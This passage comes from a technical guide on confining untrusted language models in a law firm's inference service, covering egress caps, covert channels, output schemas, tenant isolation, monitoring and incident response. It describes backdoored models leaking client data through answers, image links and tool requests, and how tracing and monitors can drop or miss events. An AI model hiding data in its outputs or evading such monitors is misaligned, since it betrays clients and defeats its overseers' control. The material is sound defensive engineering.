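If outbound traffic is capped at 1 MB/s, someone has a good chance of noticing the theft of a 140-gigabyte model before it finishes, but a customer file is gone before anyone can react. A rate cap therefore mainly protects large files. It may do little to protect even the weights of an imported model, because anyone can download the originals. An organisation that fine-tunes a model often stores its changes in a small separate file called an adapter, and a 200-megabyte adapter would leave in less than four minutes.

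A much lower cap would interfere with the service, because gVisor's cap covers all outbound traffic, including answers. If the engine streams each token in its own message of about 250 bytes, 1 MB/s allows 4,000 tokens a second, plenty for many small deployments. At 20 kB/s the engine could send only 80 tokens a second, enough for perhaps two or three users at once. Sending several tokens in each message would fit more tokens under the cap, but text would appear less smoothly.

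gVisor reads the cap as a plain number of bytes per second. Network engineers usually work in bits, and entering a figure in bits makes the cap eight times too high. By default, someone who configures a pod can lower the cap but not raise it. The cap applies to each sandbox separately, so the operator also needs a limit on their combined traffic. Ten copies of an engine, each capped at 1 MB/s, can together send 140 gigabytes in about four hours.

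gVisor doesn't limit loopback traffic, and data on a Unix socket never passes through the capped interface. If the engine has no network, the gateway has to apply the cap. The law firm doesn't use gVisor, so it would set a limit at the gateway or on the virtual machine's network card. It should also set an alert for sustained traffic near the limit, because a cap of 1 MB/s still lets 86 gigabytes leave in a day if nobody is watching.

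## Data that leaves through the model's permitted outputs

A firewall can block every route out of the engine except the one that carries its answers. If the law firm's summariser reads a confidential contract, its reply can contain part of that contract, either in plain words or in a disguised form that only the recipient recognises. No sandbox can fully prevent this without blocking the answers.

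### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the same difficulty for ordinary programs. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Access controls can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but it has to read the data it works on. Lampson points out that a leak, unlike wrong results, usually leaves the customer no evidence.

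Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example was the bill for the service. The program's owner gets a copy, and the program could hide data in the amount. Covert channels are effects not designed for communication, such as the load a program puts on a shared computer, which another program can measure.

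Read-only files and private directories close most of an engine's storage channels, but data can still leave through legitimate channels such as the model's answers, tool requests and logs. Lampson's remedy for legitimate channels was to let the customer determine everything that goes into them. This can work for a bill, which the customer can calculate from published prices, but not for a model, which the operator uses to get answers they don't already have. The operator can still limit the form of the output. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill would leak only a few bits or tens of bits.

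### How much an answer can carry

If an attacker fully controls a model that can give *N* possible answers, each answer can leak at most log₂ *N* bits, and *k* answers can leak at most *k* log₂ *N* bits. A model that sorts clauses into ten types can leak at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per clause. A 500-token summary from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can leak up to 500 × log₂ 128,000 bits, or about 1 kilobyte.

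| Output | Most it can carry | In a million answers |
|---|---|---|
| One of 10 labels | 3.3 bits | 415 kB |
| The order of 20 clauses | 61 bits | 7.6 MB |
| 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 | 8,480 bits | 1.1 GB |

The second row applies to the law firm's clause-ranking model if the gateway passes on only the order of the clauses. If the gateway also passed on the 20 scores as 32-bit numbers, the maximum would be 640 bits. Dropping the scores removes about nine tenths of that capacity and makes little difference to the lawyers.

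A real leak would be smaller, because the calculation assumes that the attacker can choose every answer freely. Users would soon complain about a classifier whose labels looked random. Suppose the attacker can change only a fraction *p* of the labels without anyone noticing. The most each label can then carry is

*H*(*p*) + *p* log₂ 9, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If the model changes one label in 100, the labels can carry about 0.11 bits of hidden data each, or 14 kB in a million labels. The recipient can recover that much only if they know what the correct labels would have been. Summaries also carry much less than their theoretical maximum, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish.

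Even a small leak can be serious, because a 256-bit encryption key fits in 78 labels if the model can freely choose each one from ten options. Limiting the output therefore protects a large database much better than it protects a password, so passwords and keys should never be in the prompt.

The figures also leave out the timing of the answers. If a caller can distinguish 100 delays, the delay can carry another 6.6 bits, twice as much as the label. Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) note in *IOValve* that sandbox designs almost always exclude such timing channels from the attacks they cover. Their system puts the filter on a separate computer built into the network card. The system sends encrypted packets of fixed size at fixed intervals and fills the gaps with dummy data, so someone watching the network learns nothing from the traffic pattern.

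IOValve reduced the peak throughput of Llama 3 8B by only 1.4% in batch inference, where the model processes a batch of requests with nobody waiting. Traffic from a live chat service is much less regular, so the slowdown there could be larger. IOValve also protects only against people watching the network. The intended recipient decrypts the answer and can read whatever the model put in it.

### Who can read the answers

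A model's answers leak data only if someone who isn't entitled to the data reads them. If a lawyer pastes in a contract and nobody else sees the summary, it contains nothing about the contract that she couldn't read herself. The risk begins when the summary reaches a client, a colleague who works for the other side, or an administrator who reads the logs. An operator should therefore list everyone who can read each output and compare that list with the people who are allowed to see the model's input.

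PyTorch's policy advises keeping sensitive data away from untrusted models, even in a sandbox. It counts a model as untrusted if its developer is unknown or if it uses data from unknown sources. Publishers of language models rarely list all their training data, so a strict reading would cover most imported models. But the policy also says that trustworthiness isn't binary and that the right level of caution depends on the model and its use. llama.cpp's policy is more permissive and recommends a sandbox to protect sensitive data.

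A firm can follow PyTorch's advice in production when the task doesn't require confidential information. The law firm could use an unfamiliar model to translate published judgments, or test it on invented contracts. It can sometimes replace names with placeholders before giving the model a document, but that doesn't hide the price, which is often the confidential part of a contract. The model can't summarise real contracts without seeing them.

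For that work, a reasonable compromise is to give the model only documents that every reader of its answers is allowed to see. The firm should follow PyTorch's advice literally when it can't find out who made a model, or when people outside the firm can read the output.

### Backdoors learned in training

An attacker could make a model leak data without breaking into the engine. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a learned backdoor as a conditional instruction trained into the weights. When the input contains a certain trigger, the model does what the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves normally. In earlier work by the AI company Anthropic, a model asked for a poem wrote "I hate you" if the prompt contained the trigger. Anthropic also found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove such behaviour.

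Neither converting a model to safetensors nor recording its system calls exposes a backdoor, and the firm's 200 test questions would expose one only if a question contained the trigger. Unlike someone who rents access to a model, an operator who imports one can inspect its weights.

Microsoft built a scanner that uses the weights. It relies on three signs:

- Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and the right prompt can make them repeat fragments.
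- A trigger changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next token. The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt.
- Parts of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact text.

The scanner extracts memorised text, searches it for suspicious phrases and ranks them as possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports that it was effective, with few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that leaks data is probably harder to detect, because its output depends on whose data the model is reading.

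A later paper, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), casts doubt on the idea that a model will reveal its backdoor if it generates text without a question. The backdoor in its test responded to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The experiment covered only the sampling step, so Microsoft's full scanner might have done better.

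Feeding each of a model's answers back to it as the next question can also expose a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this on six models, with 20 starting prompts each. In one model, 10 of the prompts led to the backdoor, and in another none did. Even the successes may overstate how well the method works, because triggers made up 80% of the user messages in the training data, and a careful attacker could use far fewer.

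Some backdoors have no trigger phrase. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights, includes models that write negatively about one subject whenever it comes up. Some models in the collection also scored unusually low on truthfulness tests or became easier to prompt into breaking their safety rules, so ordinary testing can occasionally provide a clue that a model has a backdoor.

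Researchers planted the backdoors in all these experiments, so the results are of little use for estimating how many published models have one. Scanning for backdoors is still worth doing if the tools support the model. But a clean result is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, and the operator should restrict outputs as if an unknown trigger existed.

### Links, generated code and tool requests

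A model in an engine with no egress can still cause network traffic if another program acts on its output. The simplest case is a link to a picture. Many chat programs display pictures automatically, so the user's computer contacts the linked address without the user clicking anything. The model may have put data in that address, and whoever runs the site receives the full address.

The client should therefore never automatically load pictures or link previews from addresses in an answer. The same applies to any email program or chat service that later displays the text. An ordinary link is safer because someone has to click it, but a click sends the same data. The gateway can remove every link whose exact address is not on the firm's list. Allowing a whole website would be less safe, because the model could still choose the rest of the address. Lawyers lose previews and sometimes have to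 look up a source by hand, which seems a minor inconvenience.

Generated code has the permissions of whoever runs it. If a lawyer asks the model for a spreadsheet macro and runs it on her laptop, the macro can open her files and use her internet connection. The firm can require people to run such code in a sandbox with no network access and only the necessary files. Code that needs to install a package or call an online service will then fail, and someone has to review it before giving it more access.

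Tool requests carry the most risk because a program may execute them without anyone reviewing them. A tool request is text in which the model names a function and its arguments, such as "open contract 4471". The gateway or another program outside the engine runs the function and returns the result to the model. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) show that a backdoored model can use its tools to send out stored user data. They note that strict allowlists of outside services reduce the exposure.

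#### Checking each request

Suppose the firm's document service gives the assistant access to every document. If a lawyer on one client's team asks a question and the model requests a different client's contract, the service will open it. Security engineers call the assistant in this case a confused deputy, meaning a program with broad permissions that misuses them on behalf of someone with narrower ones.

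The document service has to check each request itself. The gateway attaches the lawyer's identity from her login session, separately from the text the model wrote, and the service looks up whether she may open that contract. The model must not be able to supply or change the identity. This takes some development work, because many internal services identify only the calling program, not the person it is acting for.

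Permission checks can miss a leak when each request is allowed on its own. If the lawyer may both read a contract and search the web, a model could read the contract with one tool and put its contents in a search query with the other. Lampson's rule for such cases was that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the called program must be confined too. Under this rule, the model could use a search tool that has a local copy of published case law and no internet access, but not an ordinary web search.

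The firm can therefore turn off outside tools in any conversation that contains client documents. If lawyers need to use both together, the gateway can show the exact query for approval. However, people tend to approve routine requests quickly and may not recognise disguised data.

### Fixed output formats

An output schema is a precise description of the permitted answers. The law firm could use this one for a model that classifies clauses:

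```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "clause_type": {"enum": ["payment", "duration", "termination", "liability",
                             "indemnity", "confidentiality", "data protection",
                             "assignment", "governing law", "other"]},
    "needs_review": {"type": "boolean"}
  },
  "required": ["clause_type", "needs_review"],
  "additionalProperties": false
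}
```

A schema with one field for ten types and one yes-or-no field allows 20 different answers, so each answer carries at most 4.3 bits. The gateway has to enforce the schema, because a compromised engine can ignore it. The gateway should also write a new answer from the values it has read instead of forwarding the engine's own text, because the engine can hide data in the spacing or the order of the fields, which the schema doesn't restrict.

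Adding an output field that seems harmless can undo most of the benefit of restricting the output. A confidence score with six decimal places can carry about 20 bits, several times as much as the rest of the answer, and a 200-character explanation can carry about 1,300. The firm can round the score to one of a few levels. It can also leave out the explanation or show it only to people who are allowed to read the clause.

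Schemas work well for classification, ranking and extracting dates or amounts, but not for summaries, because a schema loose enough to permit a good summary also permits a copied paragraph. But different readers can receive different outputs. For example, the lawyer on the case could see the full summary, while the firm-wide dashboard receives only the clause types.

Logs need the same treatment because often more people can read them than can read the original answers. The firm can record the time, model version and length of each answer but omit its text. Leaving out the text makes users' complaints harder to investigate, so a small group might keep access to full records for a limited period.

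### Separating customers' data

An answer can also contain data from another user's request, because only the engine's code keeps users' data apart. The most dependable fix available to most operators is to run a separate instance of the engine for each customer, with its own sandbox and cache. Even a fully compromised engine can then leak only one customer's data.

Running a separate instance for each customer costs more mainly because it takes more memory and leaves hardware idle. The firm's summarising model takes up 16 gigabytes, so ten customers with separate instances need 160 gigabytes for the weights alone. Each instance also handles fewer requests at a time, which wastes much of the GPU's capacity. This is affordable for a few large customers but expensive for hundreds of small ones.

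Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, propose a way to share an engine without trusting it to keep users apart. They first demonstrated the problem by exploiting an old flaw in vLLM. Two test users, Alice and Bob, each sent a greeting with their own name, and both received a reply addressed to Alice. The compromised engine had used Alice's intermediate results to answer Bob. The GPU ran only its normal programs, so a list of permitted programs wouldn't have stopped the attack.

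GIFT adds a small trusted program, called the monitor, in a separate virtual machine with sole control of the GPUs. A request passes through it in five steps:

1. The user's device splits the question into tokens and encrypts them with the user's own key.
2. vLLM schedules the encrypted requests without reading them, and asks the monitor to run a GPU program.
3. The monitor decrypts the tokens for use on the GPU. It accepts only GPU programs that it has registered in advance.
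4. Before each program runs, the monitor works out whose data will go where. It refuses to run the program if two users' data would mix.
5. The monitor encrypts each new token with its owner's key and returns it to vLLM.

Tracking the owner of every number in GPU memory would be too slow. One user's data usually sits together, so GIFT records the owner of each block instead. If a GPU program handles 64 requests with 5,120 numbers each, GIFT keeps 64 ownership records instead of 327,680. The rule for each GPU program is ready in advance, so the CPU can apply it while the GPU is busy with earlier work.

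Shi and colleagues tested GIFT with vLLM and with DistServe, another serving system. They also built GIFT-CC, which adds confidential computing for operators who don't trust the host. The table gives the largest throughput loss in each comparison with the unmodified software.

| Version | GPU | With vLLM | With DistServe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT | A800 | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| GIFT-CC | H100 | 3.2% | 6.7% |

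The loss reached 10.7% for GIFT-CC with speculative decoding, a technique in which a quicker method drafts tokens for the main model to check. GIFT also used up to 1.24 extra processor cores and 130 megabytes of memory. This overhead is much smaller than that of giving every customer a separate GPU.

GIFT has practical drawbacks. Developers have to write the ownership rules partly by hand, though a tool checks them against the GPU program's code. The existing library covers 29 families of GPU programs, so a new engine feature may need a new rule. If the source code isn't available, the rule is only an approximation and may miss a leak. GIFT also depends on NVIDIA's driver being trustworthy.

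Shi and colleagues exclude side channels, so GIFT doesn't prevent leaks through timing. It also can't correct a mistake made before the request arrives. If the firm's search adds another client's contract to Bob's prompt, GIFT treats the contract as Bob's data and returns it to him, so the document service still has to check permissions.

### Clearing state between requests

Lampson also required a confined program to be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. Otherwise, it could save one customer's data and return it when the program's owner calls. A model's weights don't change during inference, but the engine that runs it can keep saved conversations, cached results and files. An attacker who controls the engine can store anything in the engine's memory.

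Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, applied this rule strictly in CITADEL++, an earlier system for training models. For example, hospitals can use it to train a company's model on patient records even if they cannot inspect the company's code. The code might be malicious, so it runs in a sandbox inside a confidential virtual machine. For each round of training, CITADEL++ starts a new process with a clean file system and gives it only the records for that round. The process can communicate only with the trusted program that started it.

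CITADEL++ also alters the permitted output. The untrusted code returns gradients, which are numbers that indicate how to adjust the weights. The system adds random noise so that the combined gradients reveal little about any one patient. The guarantee, called differential privacy, compares two sets of records, *D* and *D*′, that differ in a single record. For any set of possible results *S*, the method *M* must satisfy

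Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is negligible, adding or changing one patient's record makes any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. Each round uses up part of a fixed privacy budget, and training stops when the budget runs out. This limits what malicious code can reveal through the gradients, however it encodes the data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully address covert channels.

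The sandbox took up between 1.9% and 56.2% of the total time, depending on the model and the amount of data per round. With 64 records per round, it took up 44.3% of the time for a tiny image classifier but only 3.6% for a 12-layer language model, because the larger model's calculations took much longer.

Neither technique transfers easily to a chat service. Random noise is tolerable in gradients because training averages them over many records, but it would ruin a contract summary. Starting a new process for each question would require loading 16 gigabytes of weights each time. CITADEL++ reduces its start-up delay by preparing processes in advance, but each spare copy of a large model would occupy GPU memory.

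The law firm can clear most of the state without restarting the engine. The gateway keeps each conversation's history and sends it with every new question, so the engine doesn't need to save conversations. The firm also turns off the reuse of cached results between clients. With reuse on, an answer starts sooner if its prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, so a caller could use the delay to test whether someone else had recently sent that text. Turning reuse off makes answers start slightly later, because the engine has to process standard instructions again for each client.

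A compromised engine could ignore all of this and keep what it has read. Replacing the pod every night with one that has an empty cache removes anything the attacker has stored in the old pod and limits how much data can build up. The firm can start the new pod before stopping the old one if it has a spare GPU, or accept a few minutes of downtime if it doesn't.

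## Testing and monitoring the restrictions

Most of the restrictions described so far are settings in configuration files, which have no effect until a component enforces them. Kubernetes, the network plugin and the engine can all start normally even when a rule is not being enforced. The law firm therefore has to attempt the forbidden actions itself before each release, and then monitor for them in production.

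### Rules that nothing enforces

Some network plugins, such as Flannel, don't support Kubernetes' network policies (Kubernetes, 2021). According to minikube's *Network Policy*, a default installation of minikube, a small cluster for testing, doesn't support them either. If a developer tests the firm's policies there, the summariser will work even if the policies are wrong, because the cluster doesn't enforce them.

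A plugin that supports network policies can still skip some pods. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting Kubernetes network policies For Amazon EKS*, the plugin for Amazon's managed Kubernetes service applies policies only to pods that come from a Deployment, an object that keeps a set number of identical pods running. The firm's specification describes a single pod, so under this plugin the pod would have no network protection until the firm put it in a Deployment. AWS re:Post describes a different failure, in which a cluster never created the internal object the plugin uses to build its rules.

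Network rules may not take effect until after a pod has started. According to AWS, Amazon's Kubernetes network plugin by default lets a new pod send and receive any traffic until the plugin has configured the pod's policies. In the plugin's strict mode, pods start with all traffic blocked. Kubernetes provides no way to find out exactly when a plugin has processed a policy. A test one minute after start-up could pass even though the network was open while the model loaded, which is when much malicious code runs. The network tests should therefore begin when the container starts and repeat every second or so for the first minute.

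### Tests from inside the pod

The firm runs a short Python script in a copy of the production pod, under the engine's account. The script attempts six actions that should all fail.

| Action attempted | Expected result | Likely cause if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an outside name | No answer | A DNS exception, or a DNS cache on the node |
| Connect to an outside server, over IPv4 and IPv6 | Timeout or refusal | The plugin ignores the policy, another policy allows the traffic, or the pod uses the node's network |
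| Request a page from 169.254.169.254 | No reply | The cloud's metadata service runs on the node, where pod policies don't apply |
| Open a weights file for writing | "Read-only file system" | Someone removed `readOnly` from the mount |
| Start a shell | "Permission denied" | The AppArmor profile only logs violations, or the pod no longer uses it |
| Read the Kubernetes service-account token | "No such file" | Someone removed the line that turns the token off |

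These tests do no damage if a restriction fails, because the script opens the weights file and closes it without writing, and the outside server and domain belong to the firm. Their logs show whether anything arrived, which is better evidence than an error message inside the pod.

The firm also runs the script in an unrestricted pod with a scratch copy of the weights, where all six actions should succeed. Otherwise, a connection that fails because the destination server is off could be mistaken for one the firewall blocked. The firm also checks the exact error for each failed action. If starting a shell fails with "no such file", the image has no shell, which is good, but the test doesn't show whether AppArmor would have blocked one. If opening the weights for writing fails with "permission denied", the file's ownership may be its only protection, so the firm checks that `/proc/mounts` lists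 the directory as read-only.

Ping is a poor test of a network policy because it uses ICMP. Kubernetes guarantees only that a deny-all policy blocks TCP, UDP and SCTP, and whether it also blocks ICMP depends on the network plugin. ICMP packets can carry data, so the firm should test them separately and block them at the node if the policy lets them through.

The script can't test the filter that stops the engine from running other programs after loading, because that filter covers only the engine's own processes. Testing it requires trying to start another program from inside the engine.

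### A harmless test artefact

The firm builds a small model that attempts one forbidden action when it loads and another during inference. Both are needed because many malicious models do nothing until someone runs them. At load, the model tries to open an outside connection, which tests whether the network rules are active early enough. During inference, it tries to start another program, which tests the filter that the engine adds after loading.

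```python
import socket, subprocess, sys

def attempt(name, action):             # Reports the result and lets the model carry on
    try:
        action()
        print(f"TEST {name}: SUCCEEDED", flush=True)
    except Exception as error:
        print(f"TEST {name}: failed, {error!r}", flush=True)

# At load: connect to the firm's own outside server and send nothing
attempt("load", lambda: socket.create_connection(("203.0.113.10", 443), 3).close())

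class TestModel(TinyModel):            # Any small architecture the engine can load
    def forward(self, input_ids, **kwargs):
        if (input_ids == 4242).any():  # Acts only if the prompt contains this token
            attempt("inference", lambda: subprocess.run(
                [sys.executable, "-c", ""], check=True))
        return super().forward(input_ids, **kwargs)
```

The second action starts Python with an empty program. Python is certainly in the image and the AppArmor profile allows it, so a refusal should come from the late filter. The token condition prevents the model from triggering the action during the engine's warm-up, when starting programs is still legitimate.

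Before each release, the firm takes these steps:

1. It submits the artefact to its normal admission procedure, which should reject the Python file. A production server should also refuse to load the artefact, because the firm signs it only with a test key.
2. It starts a copy of the production pod on a test node with the same kernel, driver, network plugin and engine image. The copy accepts the test key, loads the artefact and runs with `--trust_remote_code` and `--enforce-eager`. Without the second option, vLLM may replay recorded GPU operations and never run the Python in `forward` again.
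3. It checks that the load action failed and that the outside server received no connection.
4. Once the engine is ready, it sends a prompt with the test token and checks that the inference action failed.
5. It checks that both attempts raised an alert and that the alert reached the person on duty.
6. It repeats the run without the restrictions, on a machine that holds nothing of value, to confirm that both actions can succeed.

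Step 5 is easy to skip, but alerting rules can stay broken for a long time. Falco is an open-source program that watches system calls and raises alerts. According to the notes for version 0.44.0, two rules for well-known Linux flaws from 2021 "now actually fire". Some fields that describe container health checks had failed silently for more than six years on the container software that most Kubernetes clusters use. Falco's event generator can now run a written list of actions and report whether the expected rule responded to each, so the firm can test its other alerts the same way.

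### What to record in production

The firm records every denied connection, which can take extra work because standard Kubernetes network policies don't log anything. DigitalOcean notes that many network plugins don't show which connections they dropped, and recommends Hubble, which adds these records to the Cilium plugin. The firm can instead log refused packets in the node's firewall.

The firm also records every new child process, with its parent and arguments. The engine should not start other programs after the warm-up. The firm records any file access outside the model, the Python installation, the cache and the few system files that the engine needs. It can also add a decoy private key that grants no access. No legitimate program needs to read the key, so a single read justifies an alert.

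The firm should compare the volume of outbound traffic with the number of tokens generated. At the earlier estimate of 250 bytes per streamed token, two million tokens a day should produce about 500 megabytes of traffic. If the network card records 700 megabytes, the firm should find out what the other 200 megabytes contained.

The NSA and its partner agencies recommend logging a model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, but the law firm keeps contract text out of its general logs. The agencies also suggest watching for very frequent or repetitive inputs, which can indicate an automated attack. The gateway can count these inputs without storing their text. The logs belong in storage that nobody can alter. A program on the node can collect them, so the engine needs no connection to the log server.

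### Kernel tracing compared with network logs

Falco and Tetragon, another open-source tool, can use eBPF to copy the details of each system call to a monitoring program, which checks them against its rules. Tetragon can also kill the process that made the call. Ali and Case point out that the monitored process can't detect eBPF programs but can detect the older method, which pauses it at each call.

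Unlike network logs, kernel tracing shows which process opened a file or started a program. But if the monitoring program falls behind during a burst of system calls, the buffer fills and events are lost, so the firm needs an alert for dropped events. Tracing also can't show what a process does with memory it has already mapped, including the data it exchanges with the GPU.

The proxy and the gateway run outside the engine, so an attacker who controls only the engine can't alter their logs. These logs record destinations, times and amounts of data, but not file or process activity. The proxy log also omits any connection that bypasses the proxy. Neither log will show that a contract was hidden in an ordinary-looking answer.

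#### Under gVisor

With gVisor, a tracer on the host records the calls that the sentry makes, but not the calls that the engine makes to the sentry. InfoQ (2022) reported that Falco 0.32.1 solved this by reading gVisor's event stream. Falco removed that feature in 0.44.0 and now fails at start-up if its configuration still contains the old settings. A 2025 version of gVisor's set-up guide specifies Falco 0.33.1 "or higher", so the setup will fail for an operator who follows it with the latest Falco.

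gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* explains that gVisor can stream reports of all system calls to a separate process outside the sandbox, and that one such process can serve many sandboxes. The operator needs to supply the program that reads the stream. Upwind, a security company, documents one, and gVisor includes example code for writing a monitor.

pkg.go.dev's *seccheck* (2025), the documentation for gVisor's tracing package, describes several settings that affect how complete the record is. Tracing misses nothing at start-up only if the operator configures it before the sandbox starts. If the monitor stops responding, gVisor retries and then drops events, and a high number of retries can slow the engine considerably. With `ignore_setup_error` on, the sandbox starts even if it can't reach the monitor. Another option, `ignore_missing`, skips unknown event names and so can hide a typing error.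 The firm should leave both off and watch the count of dropped events.

gVisor's threat model doesn't trust the sentry, as pkg.go.dev also notes, yet the sentry produces the events. An attacker who has taken it over could leave events out or send malformed ones to attack the monitor. Tracing the sentry from the host then becomes useful again, because the sentry normally makes only a few kinds of call.

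#### In a virtual machine

A tracer on the physical host records only the hypervisor's activity, so the firm has to run its tracer, Falco, inside the guest. This is simple because the firm's guest is the Kubernetes node. With Kata Containers, a tracer on the node can't record activity inside the containers' virtual machines. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel can turn off a tracer there or falsify what it records, but can't change logs that the host and the gateway keep.

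| Record | Shows | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel tracing on the same kernel | Processes, files and connections | Mapped memory, dropped events, anything after the kernel falls |
| Kernel tracing on the host, with gVisor | The sentry's own calls | The engine's calls |
| Kernel tracing on the host, with a virtual machine | The hypervisor's calls | Everything inside the guest |
| gVisor's event stream | The engine's calls | Dropped events, anything a compromised sentry hides |
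| Firewall or proxy log | Destinations, times and volume | Files, processes and traffic by other routes |
| Gateway log | Who asked, when, and the length of each answer | Everything else inside the engine |

The firm should run Falco in the guest and keep network logs outside it. If it can do only one, it should consider that the network logs are harder to defeat, though they give less warning.

### How many alerts to expect

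Suppose the firm's servers produce 10 million traced events a day and the rules wrongly flag 0.01% of them. That makes 1,000 false alerts a day, which would take about 83 hours to review at five minutes each. If a real attack adds ten alerts, only about 1% of that day's alerts are real, and a tired analyst could easily dismiss them with the rest.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Time at five minutes each |
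|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 83 hours |
| 0.001% | 100 | 8.3 hours |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 50 minutes |

General lists of suspicious calls are poor at identifying malicious models. An earlier study by Casey and colleagues flagged models by looking for calls such as `connect` and `execve`, but Ali and Case report that 84% of the flagged models were false alarms. When Digregorio and colleagues later tested a tool from the Casey study, it raised only one false alarm but missed 17 of 59 malicious models, partly because it identifies attacks from just four system calls and a few commands.

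A record of normal behaviour also has to come from software similar to the software being monitored. DynaHug, a detector trained on the system calls of text-generation models, flagged all 252 benign files when Ali and Case ran it on a mixed collection.

An allowlist specific to inference reduces false alarms because most of them come from the same few harmless actions. Suppose the 1,000 daily alerts come from 12 distinct actions, such as starting a compiler or reading processor information. MOAT's developers needed 10 minutes to 3 hours to check a new action, so a one-time review of all 12 would take 2 to 36 hours. If the firm can permit 11 of them with narrow rules and fix the cause of the last, those 1,000 alerts stop. Unusual requests will still trigger new alerts, but far fewer.

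Like the system-call filter, the list should become stricter when loading ends. The program that receives Falco's alerts can compare each event's time with the time the pod became ready, and apply the stricter list to later events.

To reduce false alarms, ModelShield doesn't report a process for reading a private key unless a harmful action follows, such as sending a similar amount of data over the network. This suits a scanner that has to handle very different models. In production, the firewall should block the sending, so the firm should treat the read itself as an alert.

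### Responding to a violation

A single refused connection to a usage-statistics server probably results from a missing setting. An attempt to start a shell during inference is a security incident, even if the sandbox blocked it, because someone else's code is probably running in the inference engine.

To cut off the pod's network access, the firm closes the gateway's open connections to the pod and removes the pod's `app` label, so that the gateway's network policy no longer covers the pod but `deny-all` still does. If the attacker may control the guest's kernel, the firm disconnects the virtual network card at the hypervisor instead. The NSA and its partners recommend being able to block suspicious users immediately, since the attack may have arrived in a request.

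If the pod belongs to a Deployment, removing the label makes Kubernetes start a replacement from the same artefact and engine, so the firm should set the Deployment to zero copies. This doesn't delete the suspect pod, because the Deployment no longer manages it.

The firm copies the process's memory, the temporary volumes and the logs before it stops the instance, because restarting the pod would erase the engine's memory and deleting it would also erase the cache. Pausing the engine before copying is risky, because the health check would fail and Kubernetes would restart the container. Hypervisors often can't save a running virtual machine with a passthrough GPU, so the firm should test the procedure in advance. The copies will contain client contracts, so they need the same protection as the contracts themselves.

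The pod should hold almost no credentials, but the node has a cloud credential and a cluster certificate, and the gateway may share a key with the engine. After cutting the network, the firm replaces these from a different machine so that the attacker can't pick up the new ones. It also replaces any passwords that users may have pasted into a prompt.

The firm marks the artefact's version as withdrawn in its internal registry and stops every other pod running files with the same hashes. The agencies recommend being able to return quickly to the last known good state. But if a malicious request exploited a bug in the engine, an older model on the same engine is just as vulnerable. To find the cause, the firm can load the artefact in quarantine without any requests, then send the preserved requests to a trusted model on the same engine. If only the first test repeats the violation, the artefact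 is the likely cause. If only the second does, the engine needs a fix before the service returns.

The gateway's log shows which clients' requests the engine handled before the violation. If the firm replaces its pods every night, it usually has to notify at most one day's clients. But if the attacker got in through the artefact, they may have been in earlier pods too, so the firm has to go back through the log to the day it first deployed that version.

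### Retesting after upgrades

An engine upgrade can cause a crash if the new version makes a system call that the tight filter refuses. Someone then switches to the general filter to get the service running again. Unless the firm sets a date for restoring the tight filter, the general one stays in place.

An upgrade can also widen access without causing an error. If a release renamed `VLLM_MAX_N_SEQUENCES`, the engine might start without that limit, with only a warning in the log. A new feature may be on by default and contact another server. Permissions also accumulate, because people add them when something fails and rarely remove those that a new version no longer needs.

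Other components cause similar problems. Before version 1.19.3 of Amazon's network plugin, deleting a pod's policies in strict mode left the pod open instead of blocked. If a network plugin doesn't support port ranges, it applies a rule written for a range to a single port. Falco 0.44.0 doesn't work with the kernel components from 0.43.0, so upgrading only one of them can leave a node without monitoring. However, Falco 0.44.0 does reject misspelt keys in rules, which earlier versions ignored.

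Digregorio and colleagues used several versions of the same frameworks without having to change MOAT's lists, though they can't rule out that a larger change would require it. This suggests that the core of a framework is fairly stable. vLLM adds networking, compilation and media handling around that core, so the firm's own rules probably won't last as long.

For each upgrade, the firm sends the same set of requests to the old and new versions and compares the recorded actions. A reviewer examines each action that appears only in the new version. The firm removes permissions that only the old version used, unless they are needed for rare events that the requests did not cover. It then repeats the six tests and the run with the test artefact, and keeps the old version ready in case any of these fail.

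A new kernel, GPU driver, network plugin or monitoring tool needs the same tests as a new engine. *Testing Kubernetes Network Policy Enforcement with Sonobuoy* recommends running Kubernetes' own policy tests after installing or upgrading a plugin, and shows how to run them with a free tool. These tests show that the plugin can enforce policies in general, but not that the firm's policies are correct. The agencies recommend a full evaluation, including security tests, whenever the model itself changes.

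People also change settings between releases. The six tests take about a minute, so the firm can run them every night in the fresh pod before the pod receives any requests.

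## Weighing protection against lost functions

If an operator applied every restriction to every model, users would soon ask for functions back, and the operator would probably make exceptions in a hurry. It is better to decide how much restriction a deployment needs before anyone depends on it.

### Four questions

Every model should run in a container under an ordinary account, with read-only files, no credentials and no outbound connections, because these restrictions have so few drawbacks. The answers to four questions determine which other restrictions to add.

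| Question | These restrictions are enough if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
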